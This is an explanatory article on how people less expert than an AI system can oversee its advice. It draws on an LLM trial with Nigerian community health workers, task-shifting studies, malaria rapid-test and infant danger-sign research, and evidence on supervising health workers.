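# Oversight of AI by people less expert than the system is meant to be

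## When the person checking knows less than the system is meant to know

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person monitors an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it, or pass the case to someone else. Legislators often require such an overseer, although research on how well oversight works has given mixed results, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says overseers are typically experts in the field or people specially trained to detect AI failures. In medicine, though, developers also build systems that give doctor-level advice to nurses, community health workers or patients, who then have to check a system that may know more than they do.

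In one case from Kano, in northern Nigeria, a community health worker saw a woman with a joint problem in her right leg, recorded a blood pressure of 163/107 and planned to give her naproxen, a common painkiller. The notes and the plan went to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and answers in ordinary language. The reply advised the health worker to measure the blood pressure again and, if it was still high, to start or adjust blood pressure drugs before giving the painkiller. It also suggested checking the joint for swelling and redness, and weighing the risks of naproxen, which can raise blood pressure. The health worker then had to decide what to change.

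The reply comes from a trial that Abaluck, Pless and colleagues ran in two clinics (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). A physician examined and treated every patient afterwards, so the health workers' plans were not carried out. The advice was open to dispute, though it sounds sensible and someone with a health worker's training would have little basis for challenging it. The researchers had instructed the model to raise high blood pressure only alongside signs of severe heart disease, and then as a low priority. The reply mentions no such signs and treats high blood pressure as urgent. Doctors also differed on this point. Academic physicians who later reviewed a selected set of plans seem to have thought extra care for high blood pressure more beneficial than the physicians who had met the patients did.

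### Two gaps

A system's intended standard is either the level of expertise its maker builds it to perform at or the level its maker assumes its users have. The expertise gap is the difference between that standard and the overseer's own competence on the task. There are therefore two possible gaps, because the overseer may know less than the output demands or less than the maker expects users to know.

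In Kano, the only gap was between the overseers' expertise and the expertise expected of the output. The health workers held three-year diplomas centred on outreach, basic care, maternal health and referral. The researchers instructed the model to act as an attending physician, and the trial's registration entry, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, describes the model's replies as second opinions meant to mirror what a reviewing physician might advise. But the researchers designed the tool for these health workers. Their instructions to the model named the workers, took account of the workers' limited skill in physical examination and listed the few tests the clinic could run.

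Someone less expert than a system's intended users can still be competent to check a particular output. Suppose a company sells a prescription checker for doctors, and a clinic gives it to a community health worker. The checker flags a plan that includes a malaria drug but no positive malaria test. The Kano clinics train their health workers in rules against this kind of overuse, so a health worker there could probably verify the flag as well as a doctor could.

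The remedies also differ, because a maker can rewrite the manual for a less expert user without making the output any easier to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. How much competence they need depends on the output.

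### Task-shifting

Health systems faced a related problem before AI, when they moved defined tasks from highly trained health workers to workers with shorter training, a practice called task-shifting. It became prominent in HIV care, where countries wanted to treat far more patients than their doctors could see. In January 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) co-sponsored the first international conference on task-shifting, in Addis Ababa. WHO's *Global health leaders convene to tackle HIV/AIDS and health worker crises* (2008) presents the practice as a way to free the time of doctors and nurses amid severe shortages. *Perspectives of health workers engaging in task shifting to deliver health care* (Coales, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) reports that WHO's 2008 guidelines made 22 recommendations, covering areas including regulation, quality of care and the organisation of clinics. Some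 writers now prefer "task-sharing", to stress that specialists and non-specialists keep joint responsibility for the patient.

The workers who take on these tasks vary widely in training. In *What do we know about community-based health worker programs?*, Scott, Beckham and colleagues (2018) counted only people with less than two years of training as community health workers, and included some with just a few hours. The Kano health workers, who have three-year diplomas, would fall outside that definition.

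In the best-known kind of trial, less trained workers take over one task and researchers compare their patients with doctors' patients. Ian Sanne and colleagues did this in South Africa, randomly assigning 812 people with HIV to have their drug treatment monitored by a nurse or a doctor. HealthDay's *Nurses safely and effectively manage HIV therapy* reported that treatment failed, by the trial's definition, in 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors'. The nurses did not do worse by more than the margin the researchers had fixed beforehand, so they met the trial's test of non-inferiority.

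Nurses took over each patient's treatment only after a doctor had started it. aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial* reports that neither the nurses nor the doctors had much experience with these drugs, and that both groups received the same lectures and followed the same national protocols. Pambazuka News' *South Africa* (2010) adds that the clinicians who had trained both groups stayed on call to answer their questions. So the trial compared nurses with doctors who were also near-beginners at this task.

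A later South African programme, STRETCH, went further by letting nurses start and renew prescriptions. It also limited which patients they could treat. In the renewal group, patients had to have undetectable virus, no severe side effects and no new opportunistic infections. *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents* reports that after a year, the share of patients with the virus under control differed by 1.1 percentage points between STRETCH and doctor-led care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, nurses and doctors can get similar results while making different decisions. In one randomised trial covered by the meta-analysis *Non-physician clinician provided HIV treatment results in equivalent outcomes as physician-provided care*, nurses were about three times as likely as doctors to change a patient's drugs.

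*Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) compared groin hernia repairs by medical doctors and associate clinicians in Sierra Leone. Associate clinicians have more education than nurses but less than doctors. Both groups used a mesh. After one year, the hernia had returned in 1 of 109 patients treated by associate clinicians (0.9%) and 7 of 102 treated by doctors (6.9%). *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) found that the counts at five years were 2 and 8, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

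Selection was even stricter in this trial. The surgeons operated only on fairly healthy adult men with uncomplicated first hernias. For the training course and the trial together, the team screened 918 patients and turned away 531 who did not meet the criteria. Senior consultants watched each trainee operate and admitted to the trial only the 11 of 13 who scored at least 4 out of 5. The associate clinicians also had three years of formal surgical training, which the doctors lacked, so the lower-ranked group was better trained for this task. A company that labelled a hernia tool "for medical doctors" would have left that group out.

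Everyday programmes do not always have such controls. Coales and colleagues cite reports of unsafe practice, burnout and staff who had no capacity for extra duties. In *Task shifting and health system design* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Panel on effective ways of investing in Health found that results are often, though not always, as good or better after tasks are shifted. The panel also warned against assuming that what works in one place will work in another.

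### Supervising upward

In these programmes, experts supervise people with less training. A consultant who watches a trainee fix a mesh can recognise a bad repair, because the consultant knows what a good one looks like, and can decide which patients the trainee may operate on. The health worker in Kano, however, had to check physician-level advice without a physician's knowledge. The HIV and hernia trials are evidence that people with shorter training can do a narrow task to a doctor's standard, but nobody in those trials had to catch a doctor's mistakes.

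The trials are still relevant to AI oversight, because the overseer of an AI system is usually a supervised worker too. The Kano clinics train their health workers, give them protocols and, at the community clinic, keep a physician available by telemedicine. A clinic can design the job of checking an AI as the trials designed the jobs of monitoring HIV drugs and repairing hernias. It can limit which outputs a health worker may accept alone, test the worker on known errors beforehand and keep an expert available. Separate evidence is needed to judge how much such supervision adds.

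The Expert Panel notes that health systems can shift tasks to machines as well as to people. On that view, two tasks shifted at the same time in Kano. The LLM took over the reviewing physician's job, and the health worker took over the job of checking the reviewer. The researchers trained the health workers to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with. That warning was sound, but it was a much weaker safeguard than the operating test that the hernia trainees had to pass.

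### Notice, judge, act, refer

An overseer's work has four steps, and a check can break down at any one of them while the rest hold.

An overseer has to notice an error before they can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this as signal detection, in which a person searches a stream of information for cues that something is wrong. They can miss a cue because of a badly designed screen, too little time, a lapse of attention or a lack of training. In Kano, the health workers reported an AI error in 0.5% of encounters, or about 3 of 642. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that the LLM's feedback had contained errors. The workers may have left some errors unreported because they had to document any they reported.

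A person who considers every recommendation may still be unable to judge which ones are sound. Abaluck and colleagues compared each AI recommendation to health workers with the plan of a physician who saw the same patient. By their count, the health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have moved their plan closer to the physician's, and about 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

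A correct judgement can also be carried out wrongly. In Kano, one reply included a reminder to the health worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker's revised plan kept the malaria drug but dropped the test, which Abaluck and colleagues attributed to user error. The patient did have a positive test. In other settings, the overseer may have no power to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (understanding of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A nurse with good judgement still lacks causal power if the software doesn't allow overrides.

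When overseers should not decide a case themselves, they can refer it to someone more expert. Referral can fail if they refer too many cases. The Kano health workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, whereas the physicians judged 33% to be seriously ill. There are other good reasons to refer a patient, and many of these patients were outside a health worker's normal scope, but a clinic that refers three patients in four still needs nearly as many doctors as before. Referral can also fail because there is nobody to refer to. In rural or underserved parts of Nigeria, health workers of this grade may in practice be the main provider.

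### Measuring the overseer

Two standard measures describe how well a checker separates errors from sound work. Sensitivity is the share of real errors the checker flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs the checker leaves unflagged. Doctors use the same terms for detecting disease. Scott and colleagues report that trained community health workers, compared with physicians, may screen young infants for bacterial infection with relatively high sensitivity and somewhat lower specificity. Such workers would find most of the sick infants and also refer some healthy ones, which is often worthwhile when a doctor can see those referred.

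For an overseer who accepts or rejects advice, a third measure matters more. Discrimination is how much more often the overseer accepts good advice than bad advice. The acceptance rate for good advice is the specificity, and the acceptance rate for bad advice is 1 minus the sensitivity, so

discrimination = specificity − (1 − sensitivity) = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

An overseer over-relies on a system by accepting its wrong output and under-relies on it by rejecting or ignoring its correct output. Over-reliance caused by undue trust in a machine is also called automation bias.

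The table uses 100 recommendations, 60 good and 40 bad. That was roughly the mix in Kano, excluding the 12% of recommendations that moved the plan neither clearly towards the physician's nor clearly away from it. The top row applies the Kano acceptance rates, rounded to whole recommendations. The middle row shows a person who rejects 65 of the 100 at random. The bottom row is an invented example of a skilled overseer.

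| Overseer | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kano rates | 22 | 38 | 13 | 27 | 67.5% | 36.7% | 4.2 points |
| Random rejection | 21 | 39 | 14 | 26 | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0 points |
| Skilled (invented) | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 58.3 points |

At the Kano rates, the health worker stops 27 of 40 bad recommendations. Someone who rejected the same share of recommendations without reading them would stop 26, because anyone who rejects most advice will reject most of the bad advice. The health worker also rejects 38 good recommendations. Of the 35 that get through, 13 are bad. That is 37%, compared with 40% before anyone checked, so the check made very little difference to the share of bad advice.

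The overseer here shows both over-reliance (13 cases) and under-reliance (38 cases). Telling this overseer to trust the machine less would probably lower both acceptance rates. Sensitivity would then rise, even though the overseer might be no better at telling good advice from bad.

The Kano figures have their own weaknesses. The physician's plan is the standard of good advice, another LLM, GPT-5, sorted the recommendations, and a trivial suggestion counts the same as a dangerous one. Health workers who did not follow a recommendation had also not necessarily judged it. The LLM made nearly four suggestions per patient, and 44% of the health workers found its advice too wordy and long, so some of it may have gone unread. A shorter list might help those workers more than training in how to judge the recommendations.

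## What non-specialists can detect: malaria tests and danger signs

The Kano health workers accepted good and bad AI advice at almost the same rate. But people with much less training usually notice when something is wrong in some other medical tasks, such as testing for malaria and screening young infants for severe illness. Community health workers do both in many countries, and researchers have compared their judgements with those of more expert people.

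### Malaria tests in Zambia

A malaria rapid test is an absorbent strip in a plastic cassette. The user pricks the patient's finger, puts a little blood into one well of the cassette and a few drops of a liquid buffer into another, and waits 15 to 20 minutes while the liquid runs along the strip. If the blood contains proteins from malaria parasites, a coloured test line appears. A second line, the control line, should appear whether or not the patient has malaria, because it shows only that the liquid ran along the strip and the chemicals worked. Even a user who knows nothing about parasites can see when the control line is missing, in which case the test is invalid and the user has to start again with a new one.

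The control line doesn't reveal every fault. It can appear even when the user has put too little blood on the strip, an error that makes the test more likely to miss malaria.

*Improving community health worker use of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Zambia* (Harvey, Jennings and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of preparing community health workers to use the test. Thirty-two workers had only the manufacturer's package instructions. Another 21 had a job aid, a large sheet of mostly pictorial instructions that the researchers had designed with the help of other community health workers. The other 26 had the job aid and three hours of training. Few of the workers had ever used a malaria test. Observers watched each worker carry out three tests and scored the third against a list of 16 steps. Workers with only the package instructions got 57% of the steps right, those with the job aid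 80%, and those with the job aid and training 90%. Some workers with only the package instructions left out the buffer or replaced it with the alcohol meant for cleaning the finger.

Each worker also read photographs of ten test results. The most common mistake was reading a faint positive or an invalid test as negative. On average, workers made this mistake 2.3 times in ten photographs with the package instructions, 1.7 times with the job aid and 0.3 times after training. The job aid reduced this mistake only a little, although it helped a great deal with the procedure. Training may have worked better because instructors had quizzed everyone on photographs of strong positive, faint positive, negative and invalid results.

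The researchers did not assign workers to the groups at random, and more of the trained group had finished secondary school. After the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender and experience, the trained group's score was 92%, so schooling probably explains little of the gap. But the researchers measured these skills immediately after the training, when they were fresh.

In a later study, *Community Health Workers Use Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests (RDTs) Safely and Accurately* (2012), Counihan, Harvey and colleagues gave 65 Zambian workers half a day of training, a job aid and supplies, and sent observers to their villages after 3, 6 and 12 months. The researchers classed eight steps as critical to safety or to a correct result. The median worker got seven of the eight right at 3 months and all eight at 6 and 12 months. Workers varied, though, and only 40% got every critical step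 right at 3 months. That share rose to 62% at 6 months and 80% at 12.

The observers also showed the workers photographs of ten tests. The table gives the share of readings that were correct.

| Control line | Test line | Meaning | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Strong | Positive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visible | Faint | Positive | 89.7% | 96.7% | 76.7% |
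| Visible | None | Negative | 94.3% | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| None | Visible | Invalid | 83.9% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| None | None | Invalid | 96.8% | 100% | 98.3% |

The workers never misread a strong positive, but by the end of the year they misread almost a quarter of the faint ones. A worker who takes a faint positive for a negative may leave a patient with malaria untreated. This loss of skill hardly showed on real tests, which only one of 59 workers misread at 12 months. Malaria was uncommon in the district during the study, so few of those tests can have been faint positives.

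At first, the workers also had more trouble with an invalid test that showed a test line than with one that showed no lines. A negative result also shows only one line, so someone who counts the lines without checking which one is missing could easily confuse the two.

Workers had more lasting trouble with blood volume. Only 53% collected the right amount at 3 months, and 61% at 12 months, when most were doing nearly everything else correctly. Those who got it wrong usually took too little. The control line can still appear when there is too little blood, so workers get no sign of the mistake and have little chance to learn from it. Counihan and colleagues knew of no visits by clinic supervisors during the year, although their own observers sometimes corrected a worker.

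A control line also helps only if the worker checks it. A year after a three-day course in western Kenya, Boyce, Menya and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) use by community health workers*, gave 103 workers ten finished tests to read. All 103 recognised the one invalid test, so they knew what a missing control line meant. But when they carried out a test themselves, only 88% checked the line, compared with 98% at the end of the course.

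### Danger signs in young infants

Severe infection in a newborn is much harder to recognise than a line on a strip. The symptoms are vague, and laboratory cultures confirm infection in only 3% to 10% of suspected cases, according to Lee, Chandran and colleagues (2014), in *Treatment of Infections in Young Infants in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. WHO therefore gives health workers a short list of danger signs to look for in babies under two months old. The 2014 version has seven:

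- fast breathing, meaning 60 or more breaths a minute
- severe chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall moves inwards as the baby breathes in
- a temperature of 38 °C or above
- a temperature below 35.5 °C
- no movement, or movement only when someone stimulates the baby
- convulsions
- poor feeding or none

Any one of these was a reason to refer the baby to hospital. The health worker doesn't have to decide which infection the baby has, or even whether it is an infection.

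The signs do identify babies in danger. *Association of clinical signs of possible serious bacterial infections* (Darmstadt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) analysed home visits to 63,017 infants in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan by community health workers who had trained for 15 to 21 days. Each of the seven signs, even when it was the only one the worker found, was associated with a higher risk of death in the following week. Babies who didn't move, or moved only when stimulated, had about 73 times the risk of babies without that sign.

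Lee and colleagues pooled studies that compared frontline health workers with physicians. In five studies of severe illness, the workers' sensitivity was 80.1% and their specificity 86.3%, meaning they found about four in five of the severely ill infants and wrongly flagged about one in seven of the others. In eight studies that included milder infections, sensitivity was about the same (82.0%) but specificity fell to 68.5%, so the workers wrongly flagged nearly one in three of the infants without such illness. Some of that difference may come from pooling different studies, and the margins of error are wide, but milder illness, which includes local infections, would plausibly be harder to tell apart from good health.

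These figures also depend on what the physician knew. In some studies, the physician only examined the baby, checking much the same signs as the health worker, while in others the physician also had laboratory tests or X-rays. Across all the studies in the review, including some where paediatricians applied the list, specificity was 83.5% against a physician's examination alone and 62.3% against a diagnosis backed by tests. A worker can therefore apply a list just as a doctor would and still flag many babies who do not have the illness, because the list itself is imperfect.

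### Ethiopia and Bangladesh

Results vary a lot between programmes. In *Health Extension Workers' diagnostic accuracy for common childhood illnesses*, Getachew, Mekonnen and colleagues (2019) watched Ethiopian community health workers assess 620 sick children aged 2 to 59 months. A health officer with more clinical training then re-examined each child. The workers identified 89% of the children with diarrhoea, but only 59% of those with respiratory infections and 39% of those with malnutrition. They rarely raised false alarms, with specificity above 90% for every illness.

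*Evaluation of community health worker's performance at home-based newborn assessment* (Jahan, Foote and colleagues, 2022) compared health workers in Bangladesh with a physician who repeated 148 newborn assessments within four hours of the worker's visit. The workers had referred 14 of the 15 babies who needed it (a sensitivity of 93.3%) and wrongly referred 5 of the other 133 (a specificity of 96.2%). Only ten workers took part, and because so few babies needed referral, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%. Even the low end of that range is above the Ethiopian result for respiratory infections.

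One likely reason is that the Bangladeshi workers had an easier question. They had to decide whether to refer a baby, and any one of ten danger signs was enough. A worker could miss one sign and still refer the baby because of another. The Ethiopian workers had to name each illness the child had, so finding diarrhoea didn't make up for missing malnutrition.

The illnesses also differed in how easily they came to the worker's attention. Parents usually report diarrhoea, but malnutrition was not among the common reasons they gave for coming. A worker generally has to look for malnutrition by measuring the child's arm or checking for swollen feet.

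Training differed as well. The Bangladeshi workers, most of whom were graduates, had five days of training for this study, followed by monthly refreshers and weekly meetings. Nine in ten of the Ethiopian workers had trained in the childhood illness programme, but only about half of those had done so in the previous four years.

The Ethiopian workers also skipped parts of the examination. They didn't count the breathing rate of about a quarter of the children who came with a cough or difficult breathing, and they checked only a third of the children with diarrhoea for dehydration. An observer was in the room, so ordinary practice may be worse. In Bangladesh, the workers used a tablet app that required them to answer each question before continuing. The two studies differed in all of these ways at once, so they don't show how much each difference mattered.

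People who have a list of checks may not do all of them. In *Evaluating implementation of “management of Possible Serious Bacterial Infection (PSBI) when referral is not feasible”*, a survey of clinics in Pakistan's Sindh province, staff used the chart booklet or a job aid in 21 of 26 assessments of sick young infants. They counted breaths in all 26 assessments, but looked for severe chest indrawing in 14 and checked for every danger sign in only two.

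### Electronic checklists

Software that requires each step should help if skipped steps are the problem. Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, tested this in Burkina Faso, in clinics usually run by nurses. Staff entered their findings on a tablet, which led them through the national guidelines for childhood illness. Districts received the programme in random order, and a specially trained nurse re-examined each child.

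The programme changed what staff checked far more than what they concluded. In districts with the tablets, staff carried out an average of 95% of the danger-sign checks, compared with 34% in districts without them. They counted the breathing of 89% of children with a cough or difficult breathing, compared with 45%. But they correctly classified the illnesses of only 79% of children, compared with 73%. They recognised 79% of pneumonia cases instead of 73%, and wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in 7% of the children without it instead of 19%, so counting breaths seems to have helped them mainly to rule pneumonia out.

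There was less room for improvement with malaria, the most common illness. Staff in both groups recognised 93% of cases, and most children with fever had a rapid test.

Better checking improved only some aspects of treatment. About 78% of children in both groups received all the medicines that the guidelines recommended for the diagnosis the staff had made. But only 10% of children received antibiotics they didn't need with the tablets, compared with 23% without. The programme also included six days of training, coaching and monthly supervision, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the tablet.

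*Clinical evaluation of the use of an mhealth intervention* (Zakus, Moussa and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 community health workers in Niger who had a checklist on a smartphone with 64 who used paper. The workers with phones asked about convulsions in 70% of cases, against 50% for the paper group, and also asked about the other main danger signs more often. They referred 11 of the 13 children who needed it, while the paper group referred 2 of 7, though these numbers are small. However, 21 of the phone group's 32 referrals were unnecessary, and its treatment was no better overall.

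Workers in both groups missed chest indrawing more often than any other sign, and they often missed fast breathing too. An on-screen prompt can make a worker look at a baby's chest, but the worker still has to know what severe indrawing looks like.

### What makes an error detectable

The workers did best when signs were easy to see or hear. They recognised every strong test line and most cases of diarrhoea. They did worse with faint signs, and when there was no sign, as with too little blood on the strip, they had particular trouble recognising the problem.

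A fixed threshold helps because it replaces a judgement with a measurement. Someone who can't say whether a baby is breathing dangerously fast can still count to 60. Chest indrawing has no such number. The rule for a faint test line is also fixed, since any line counts, but the worker still has to see whether a line is there. Harvey and colleagues point out that poor eyesight or the light of a kerosene lamp could make this difficult even for a trained worker.

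The worker must also know to give malaria drugs after a positive test, withhold them after a negative one, and repeat an invalid one. *Use of malaria RDTs in various health contexts across sub-Saharan Africa* (Boyce and O'Meara, 2017) reviewed 52 studies and found that community health workers generally followed these rules. In five of the six studies with data, they gave malaria drugs to fewer than 5% of patients who tested negative. Staff in hospitals and clinics were less consistent. In 10 of 14 studies, they gave the drugs to at least 10% of patients who tested negative, and in one study they gave them to 81%.

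The clinic staff often had more medical training, but they didn't always trust the tests, and patients expected malaria drugs. Some also had no clear guidance on what else to do for a patient with a fever. Their extra knowledge gave them more reasons to override the result, which usually led to worse decisions. However, a worker who follows the rules will also act on a wrong result, such as one caused by too little blood in the test.

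Some errors in AI advice are as easy to catch as a missing control line. Suppose an AI system recommends an antibiotic for a two-year-old but misplaces the decimal point, making the dose ten times too high. A health worker with a table of maximum doses by weight can see that the dose is over the limit and refuse to give it, without knowing how the drug works. Software could make the same comparison before the worker saw the advice.

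Now suppose the dose is correct but the system diagnoses a cold when the child has pneumonia. The reply may be clear, well organised and consistent with everything the worker typed in. From the text alone, the worker could not tell it apart from a correct reply about a child who does have a cold.

The worker is most likely to catch a mistake in the AI's advice by examining the child rather than studying the reply. If the child is breathing faster than the limit for that age, the guidelines call for action whatever the AI advised. The worker can establish this fact alone and compare the advice with a rule that experts wrote. This check can catch advice that would leave a child with a listed danger sign at home, but not a wrong diagnosis in a child who has none of the signs. It also does little to prevent unnecessary treatment, because the lists are meant to find sick children.

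A clear breach of a rule may not show that advice is bad. In Kano, the reply about the woman with joint pain broke the researchers' own instruction on blood pressure, and a health worker with that rule on a card could have noticed. But doctors disagreed on the point, so the breach was not necessarily a medical mistake.

### A control line for AI advice

A built-in control line would be very useful in an AI's answer. On a malaria test, the control line works because the worker knows in advance what it should show, and because the same liquid has to run past both the test line and the control line. If the liquid doesn't get that far, the worker can see that the control line is missing.

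The obvious way to imitate the strip's control line is to ask the AI a question with a known answer, perhaps every morning. A wrong answer would reveal a problem, but a right answer would be little evidence that the AI will be right about the next patient, because the two questions don't depend on each other the way the two lines on a strip do. A model can know the dose of a malaria drug and still misjudge a rash.

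A closer equivalent to the control line would be to make every reply begin with the facts it relies on, such as the child's age, weight, breathing rate and test results. The worker would compare these with the notes and treat the reply as invalid if anything was missing or wrong. This needs no medical knowledge, and it would also reveal when the worker had forgotten to count the breathing rate. However, a model can repeat every fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, just as the control line can appear when there is too little blood.

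The worker could also put the same question to the model several times. Conflicting answers are a good reason to refer the patient, but answers that agree may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time. A non-specialist may also struggle to tell whether two differently worded diagnoses conflict. A statement of confidence from the model would be easier to read, but it helps only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. The developer would have to check this on cases where the right answer is known.

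The malaria studies offer some guidance on how to present such a check. A malaria test counts only if a control line appears. Many AI safeguards would instead show a warning only when they found a problem, so the screen would look the same whether the check had found nothing or had never run. Workers who take an invalid malaria test for a negative one would probably take a missing warning for approval. It would be safer to mark every reply that had passed the check, and to train workers on examples of replies that had failed. Since some of the Kenyan workers stopped looking at the control line, the software could also hold back any reply that had not passed.

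Even then, a reply that passed could be wrong, and the worker might have no way to find out. The Kenyan study included a machine whose output was easier to check. It photographed the finished malaria test and read the result automatically, after the worker had recorded a reading. Workers who had used it were less likely to make mistakes when they later read tests alone, although Boyce and colleagues could not rule out chance. If the worker and the machine disagreed, the worker could pick up the cassette and look at the line again. Someone who doubts an LLM's diagnosis can examine the patient again, but can often settle the matter only by asking a person who knows more.

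## What supervision adds to the work of non-specialists

In many health programmes, a supervisor who knows more than the worker visits every month or every few months to check records, watch the worker treat patients and talk through problems. The largest collection of evidence on whether this helps is the Health Care Provider Performance Review, a database of studies from low- and middle-income countries on ways to improve health workers' practice. Rowe, Rowe and colleagues (2018) analysed 337 of its studies, from 64 countries, in *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices*.

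### How the Review measures improvement

Most of these studies measured a percentage, such as the share of patients who received the right treatment, before and after a programme began. Many also measured it in a control group without the programme. The effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

effect = (follow-up − baseline) with the programme − (follow-up − baseline) without it.

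Suppose the share of patients treated correctly rises from 40% to 58% in supervised clinics and from 42% to 46% in other clinics. The effect of supervision is 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points. Subtracting the other clinics' gain removes improvements that would have happened anyway, for example because a new drug reached every clinic.

When a study measured several practices, the researchers used the median effect. They then took the median across all the studies of a strategy, giving larger studies somewhat more weight. The weight was 1 plus the natural logarithm of the number of workers, so a study of 400 workers counted less than twice as much as a study of 20 (7.0 against 4.0). They also adjusted for some differences between settings, such as how well the workers performed at the start.

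The table gives the results for doctors, nurses and others who mostly work in clinics and hospitals. Each comparison is between one programme and its control group.

| Strategy | Comparisons | Median effect (points) | Middle half of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 | 6.1 to 20.7 |
| Supervision alone | 16 | 14.8 | 6.2 to 25.2 |
| Training and supervision | 26 | 18.0 | 6.0 to 25.2 |
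| Group problem-solving alone | 12 | 28.0 | 12.1 to 41.7 |
| Printed information or job aids alone | 8 | 1.4 | −4.8 to 6.2 |
| Phone or computer aids alone | 4 | 1.0 | −2.8 to 9.9 |

Effects varied more within each strategy than between strategies, so nobody could use the table to predict what supervision would do in a particular clinic. The adjusted results assume that workers start at about 40% correct practice, so a typical gain of 14.8 points would bring them to about 55% and still leave many mistakes.

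Training and supervision together had a larger effect than either alone, but a much smaller one than their separate effects added together. The three figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't show exactly how much supervision added to training. Rowe and colleagues also compared all the programmes that included supervision with those that didn't, allowing for each programme's other components. By that method supervision added only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −1.8 to 3.9, compared with 6.4 points for training and 13.6 for group problem-solving, in which colleagues meet to discuss problems at work and agree on solutions.

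### Why the figures for supervision differ

A later analysis of the same database found a smaller effect for supervision alone, 10.7 points instead of 14.8, mainly because it included different studies (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022, *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*).

The figure of 14.8 covers 16 comparisons and defines supervision very broadly. Besides ordinary supervision, the category included audits, inspections, peer review and even workers asking a colleague for a second opinion (Arsenault, Rowe and colleagues, 2021, *How does the effectiveness of strategies to improve healthcare provider practices*). For the 2022 analysis, the researchers separated these activities. The figure of 10.7 covers only the nine comparisons in which routine supervision was the whole programme, and it is a plain median, without the weights and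 adjustments used for the 14.8 figure.

Four comparisons, rather than either of those figures, are the closest match for a clinic that already trains its workers and gives them protocols. In each, both groups received something else, such as training, but only one also had supervision. The median gain was 4.1 points. This is a rough estimate because all four studies had a high or very high risk of bias, but like the 1.0 point above, it suggests that supervision adds less where other support is already in place.

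The 2022 analysis also covered audit with feedback, in which someone summarises a worker's records over a period and tells the worker how they did. In six comparisons where workers heard the results in person, sometimes with a written summary too, the median effect was 10.1 points, about the same as for routine supervision. Rowe and colleagues think the effects are similar because supervisors also review records and give feedback. Only one study compared in-person feedback with written feedback. Workers who heard it in person improved by 22 points more, but the study had a very high risk of bias.

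### Why job aids do little alone

In the Zambian malaria study, workers with a pictorial job aid carried out the test much better, a larger gain than the figure of 1.4 points for printed aids would suggest. Most of those workers were new to the test and mainly needed to know which step came next, which a sheet of pictures can show them.

Most studies in the Review measured something broader, such as whether patients received the right diagnosis or treatment. A leaflet doesn't help a worker who knows the right treatment but has no stock of the drug, or who skips the examination because forty people are waiting. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, add that people tend to return to old habits when the system around them stays the same. The Review's category also mixes job aids with ordinary pamphlets, and it leaves out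 printed material that formed part of a training course. So the 1.4 points measure only the effect of handing out printed material and doing nothing else.

### What supervisors do on a visit

The 2022 analysis drew on 81 studies from 36 countries. The researchers used regression on part of this evidence to look for features of supervision associated with larger effects. Regression estimates how much each feature contributes while holding the others constant.

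The effect was 8.8 to 11.5 points larger when supervisors were themselves supervised, and 14.2 to 20.8 points larger when supervisors and workers discussed problems and worked out solutions together. The ranges come from different versions of the model. Training the supervisors and giving them a standard checklist had no clear effect.

These results are better treated as ideas to test than as established facts. They appeared only in the largest set of studies, which had 58, many of them combining supervision with other measures. They did not appear in the nine studies of supervision alone. A programme that supervises its supervisors is probably also better run in other ways, and the model can't fully separate the effect of that supervision from the effect of better management. The researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual (a p-value below 0.10 instead of 0.05) and did not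 correct for testing many features at once. They rated all the evidence as low quality.

Other evidence makes joint problem-solving more plausible. *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries* (Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues, 2014) describes a Ugandan study in which private midwives assessed their own work. Facilities and procedures improved only in the group whose supervisors had learned problem-solving. Arsenault and colleagues also found that the effect of group problem-solving grew by about half a point a month, while the effect of training slowly faded. But group problem-solving usually involves a whole team and may not work the same way between one worker and one supervisor.

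More visits do not seem to help if the visits are poor. Hill and colleagues report a randomised trial in Brazil that cut supervision of family planning workers from once a month to once a quarter. The workers recruited as many new clients as before. On an average visit, the supervisor spent 59 minutes collecting statistics and 6 minutes discussing the worker's performance. The researchers who ran the trial suspected that supervision had been poor to begin with, which would explain why cutting it made no difference. In Ghana, workers recently visited by a supervisor who did not feel supported were no more productive than workers without supervision. Those who did feel supported were much more productive, although this may be partly because good workers get on better with their supervisors.

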